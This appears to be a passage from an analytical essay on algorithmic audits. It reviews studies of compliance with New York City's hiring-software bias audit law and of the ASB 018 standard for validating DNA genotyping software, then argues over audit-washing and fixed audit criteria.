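*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

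These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided theirs falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little information about employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

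Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but interviews from a companion study by Groves and colleagues suggest that employers publish selectively. People who work in the audit industry told them that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they come from auditors who have seen unpublished results.

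Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives potential plaintiffs evidence, but it may escape notice if it publishes nothing. The law therefore discourages disclosure most strongly for the tools that could harm applicants most.

### What the published audits contained

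Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

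The law's default is "historical data" from real use of the tool, and 75% of the reports used it. Employers may pool their data, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer who posted the audit. Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rule allows when there is too little historical data. The city sets no requirements for the quality of test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the result would have been much the same whatever the tool did.

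Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation, as the rule requires. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that n members of a group applied, the software selected a of them, and x further applicants are of unknown background. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie within these limits:

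a / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x)

For example, if the software selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the published ratio is 0.90. With 50 unknown applicants, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, which puts the ratio between 0.60 and 1.27.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, and most audits published their ratios without a margin of error.

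The rule also lets auditors omit ratios for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but in the audits Wright and colleagues read, it removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### Enforcement

In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action by the city to enforce the law. That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city agency. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the agency had found one.

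The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for a consultancy that sells audits under the law, so they have an interest in employers expecting stricter enforcement. But DLA Piper also warned employers in early 2026 to prepare for it. Better enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not change what those audits measure.

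### Adding governance and risk to the calculation

Lam and colleagues propose a stricter audit. Their firm, BABL AI, produced 16% of the reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues. They argue that a purely mathematical view of bias cannot capture its effects on people, and that an auditor can't trust a company's impact ratios without knowing how the company chose what to measure. Their criteria for the New York law therefore have three sections.

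| Section | Examples of what the company must show | Related part of the impact-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact analysis | Why it chose this dataset, outcome and cutoff; how uncertain the ratios are; why any group with a ratio below 0.8 is at a disadvantage | Negative impact and, to some extent, its cause |
| Governance | Who is accountable for the risk of disparate impact, whether they can influence changes to the product, and that they have already done their job | None directly |
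| Risk assessment | Who could be affected, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how it looks to several groups of stakeholders | Stakeholders and negative impact |

These requirements would improve many of the published audits. A company would have to defend its choice of test data, which would be hard if the data were random numbers. It would also have to give error margins and explain any low ratio.

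These criteria restore part of the impact-based definition, but only indirectly, because the auditor judges the company's study of the harm instead of studying the harm itself. Suppose a vendor reports in its risk assessment that its software often rejects qualified women, rates the harm as severe and justifies that rating. The assessment could satisfy the criteria even if the vendor then sold the software unchanged, because none of the criteria requires the vendor to fix the problem. The governance section makes a fix more likely, because it requires someone who can influence changes to the product to be accountable for the risk.

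The criteria also cover only bias. A tool could pass no matter how many qualified people it rejected, as long as it rejected them at the same rate across backgrounds. The criteria don't require a comparison with recruiters or with a better version of the tool. A company that explains why a group is at a disadvantage doesn't have to test the explanation by changing anything, so the criteria still don't satisfy the strong reading of "gives rise to".

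These compliance audit criteria require only a limited version of the 2021 assessment, although Brown, Davidovic and Hasan helped to write them. Even this limited version depends on the client's goodwill, since the law demands only the ratios and the client could hire an auditor who asks for nothing else.

### DNA software

Crime laboratories face a different difficulty, because their standard covers many of the right topics but demands little about any of them. Probabilistic genotyping software helps to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. An analyst enters data from a crime scene sample and from a suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

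likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the results if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means the results would be 1,000 times as probable if the suspect had contributed as if they had not. A high ratio for someone who did not contribute is a false positive and could help convict an innocent person. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say laboratories have used it in over 690,000 cases worldwide.

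Before using such software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it in an "internal validation study". In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin and colleagues treat these studies as audits and examine the standard that governs them, ASB 018, which a body of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. The standard requires a laboratory to do the following, among other things:

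- Address the software's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity and specificity concern how reliably the software includes true contributors and excludes other people, and precision concerns how much its answers vary when an analyst repeats a calculation.
- Test samples that represent the cases it intends to analyse.
- Evaluate the settings that analysts choose, and consider what happens if they misjudge the number of contributors.
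- Document the study.

Jin and colleagues found five public audit reports, all on versions of STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They listed every requirement in the standard and interpreted each as permissively as its wording allowed. On that reading, all five audits complied. They then found that the audits consistently fell short of the standard's broader aims, which they inferred from its text and an accompanying factsheet.

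The clearest case is the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. The standard was evidently meant to make laboratories test the software together with the people who use it. Yet the Maryland and Palm Beach audits used the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. New York's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 samples with DNA from five people. In several cases, the software failed to include a true contributor because of such mistakes. An audit that uses the true number therefore gives little evidence of how often the laboratory will make errors in practice.

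The laboratories also seldom said beforehand what performance would be good enough. In some of Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of the results for non-contributors were false positives, and up to 16% of those for true contributors were false negatives. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though a defence lawyer might well have expected fewer errors. One of New York's reports said that false positives were "not a failure" of the software. None of the five audits used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample, although the factsheet lists this as a purpose of validation. Colorado's report only advised analysts to be cautious.

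The standard's wording allowed all this. A laboratory can "address" precision by testing one sample, as Maryland did, and can "consider" a wrong number of contributors without measuring how many errors result. The standard treats accuracy and the analyst's choices as separate requirements, so a laboratory can study each without testing how one affects the other. It also mentions "predetermined specifications" but never requires anyone to write them down.

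The study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of what laboratories usually do. STRmix's makers count 91 American laboratories among their users, so five reports are a small sample, and an accreditor might interpret the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. Three of the audits were also older than the standard, and only Maryland claimed that its audit followed it. This weakens any claim that ASB 018 caused the shortcomings, but if laboratories could satisfy a new standard with their old audits, the standard gave them little reason to improve. Two of the study's five authors often testify as experts in cases that involve such software, so they know it unusually well and may also have a firm view of its faults.

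### Audit-washing and the case for fixed criteria

Critics call a weak audit "audit-washing" when it gives false assurance about a bad system. Lam and colleagues warn that such an audit can distract from the harms it was supposed to prevent, or even excuse them. The charge applies only if the audit is inadequate and somebody is likely to trust it.

The DNA case supports both parts. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court treated a program's compliance with standards, including those of the ASB, as a reason to let the jury hear its results. An audit can comply with such standards without setting any limit on the software's use, and a judge who knows this should give compliance much less weight.

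In New York, the evidence that audits are inadequate is stronger than the evidence that they mislead people. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", which impact ratios cannot establish. The press also reported that companies would have to prove that their software wasn't sexist or racist. But trained students often failed to find the audit reports in half an hour, so the reports probably give few applicants false comfort. Employers choosing software are more likely to be misled, because vendors show them the audits.

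Defenders of fixed criteria can reply that open-ended studies of harm are no better protected against abuse, as Bogen's warning about companies that avoid awkward topics suggests. They can add that two such studies may have nothing in common. Fixed criteria are supposed to make audits comparable, give regulators something to enforce and lead to a verdict.

The New York audits are partly comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 of them into one dataset, which would have been impossible if the audits had been essays about harm. However, 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's formula does not allow because it divides by the highest rate. Auditors had therefore applied a one-line definition in different ways. Enforcement is also simpler in principle when an official only has to check whether a summary is on a website. In practice, the city missed most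 of the potential violations that the Comptroller found, and checking is harder because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

New York sets no acceptable ratio and ASB 018 sets no acceptable error rate, so neither rule determines whether a tool passes or fails. The argument for fixed criteria is therefore stronger than these two examples suggest. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, by contrast, judges applied a definite limit and excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. A defendant could not have had the results excluded on the basis of a report that only advised caution.

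Jin and colleagues want each laboratory to state in advance which samples it intends to analyse and what performance it will accept, in terms that a test could prove wrong, rather than have a standard impose the same threshold on every laboratory. They also want defence lawyers and independent experts to help write the standards, because laboratories have reasons to prefer flexible wording. The same approach could work for hiring. An open-ended study that consulted applicants, among others, could identify the harms that matter for a type of software, and a regulator could turn the most serious ones into fixed tests, such as selection rates at the cutoffs employers actually use. The regulator would have to repeat the study periodically, since auditors who only run the fixed tests have no reason to look for new harms.
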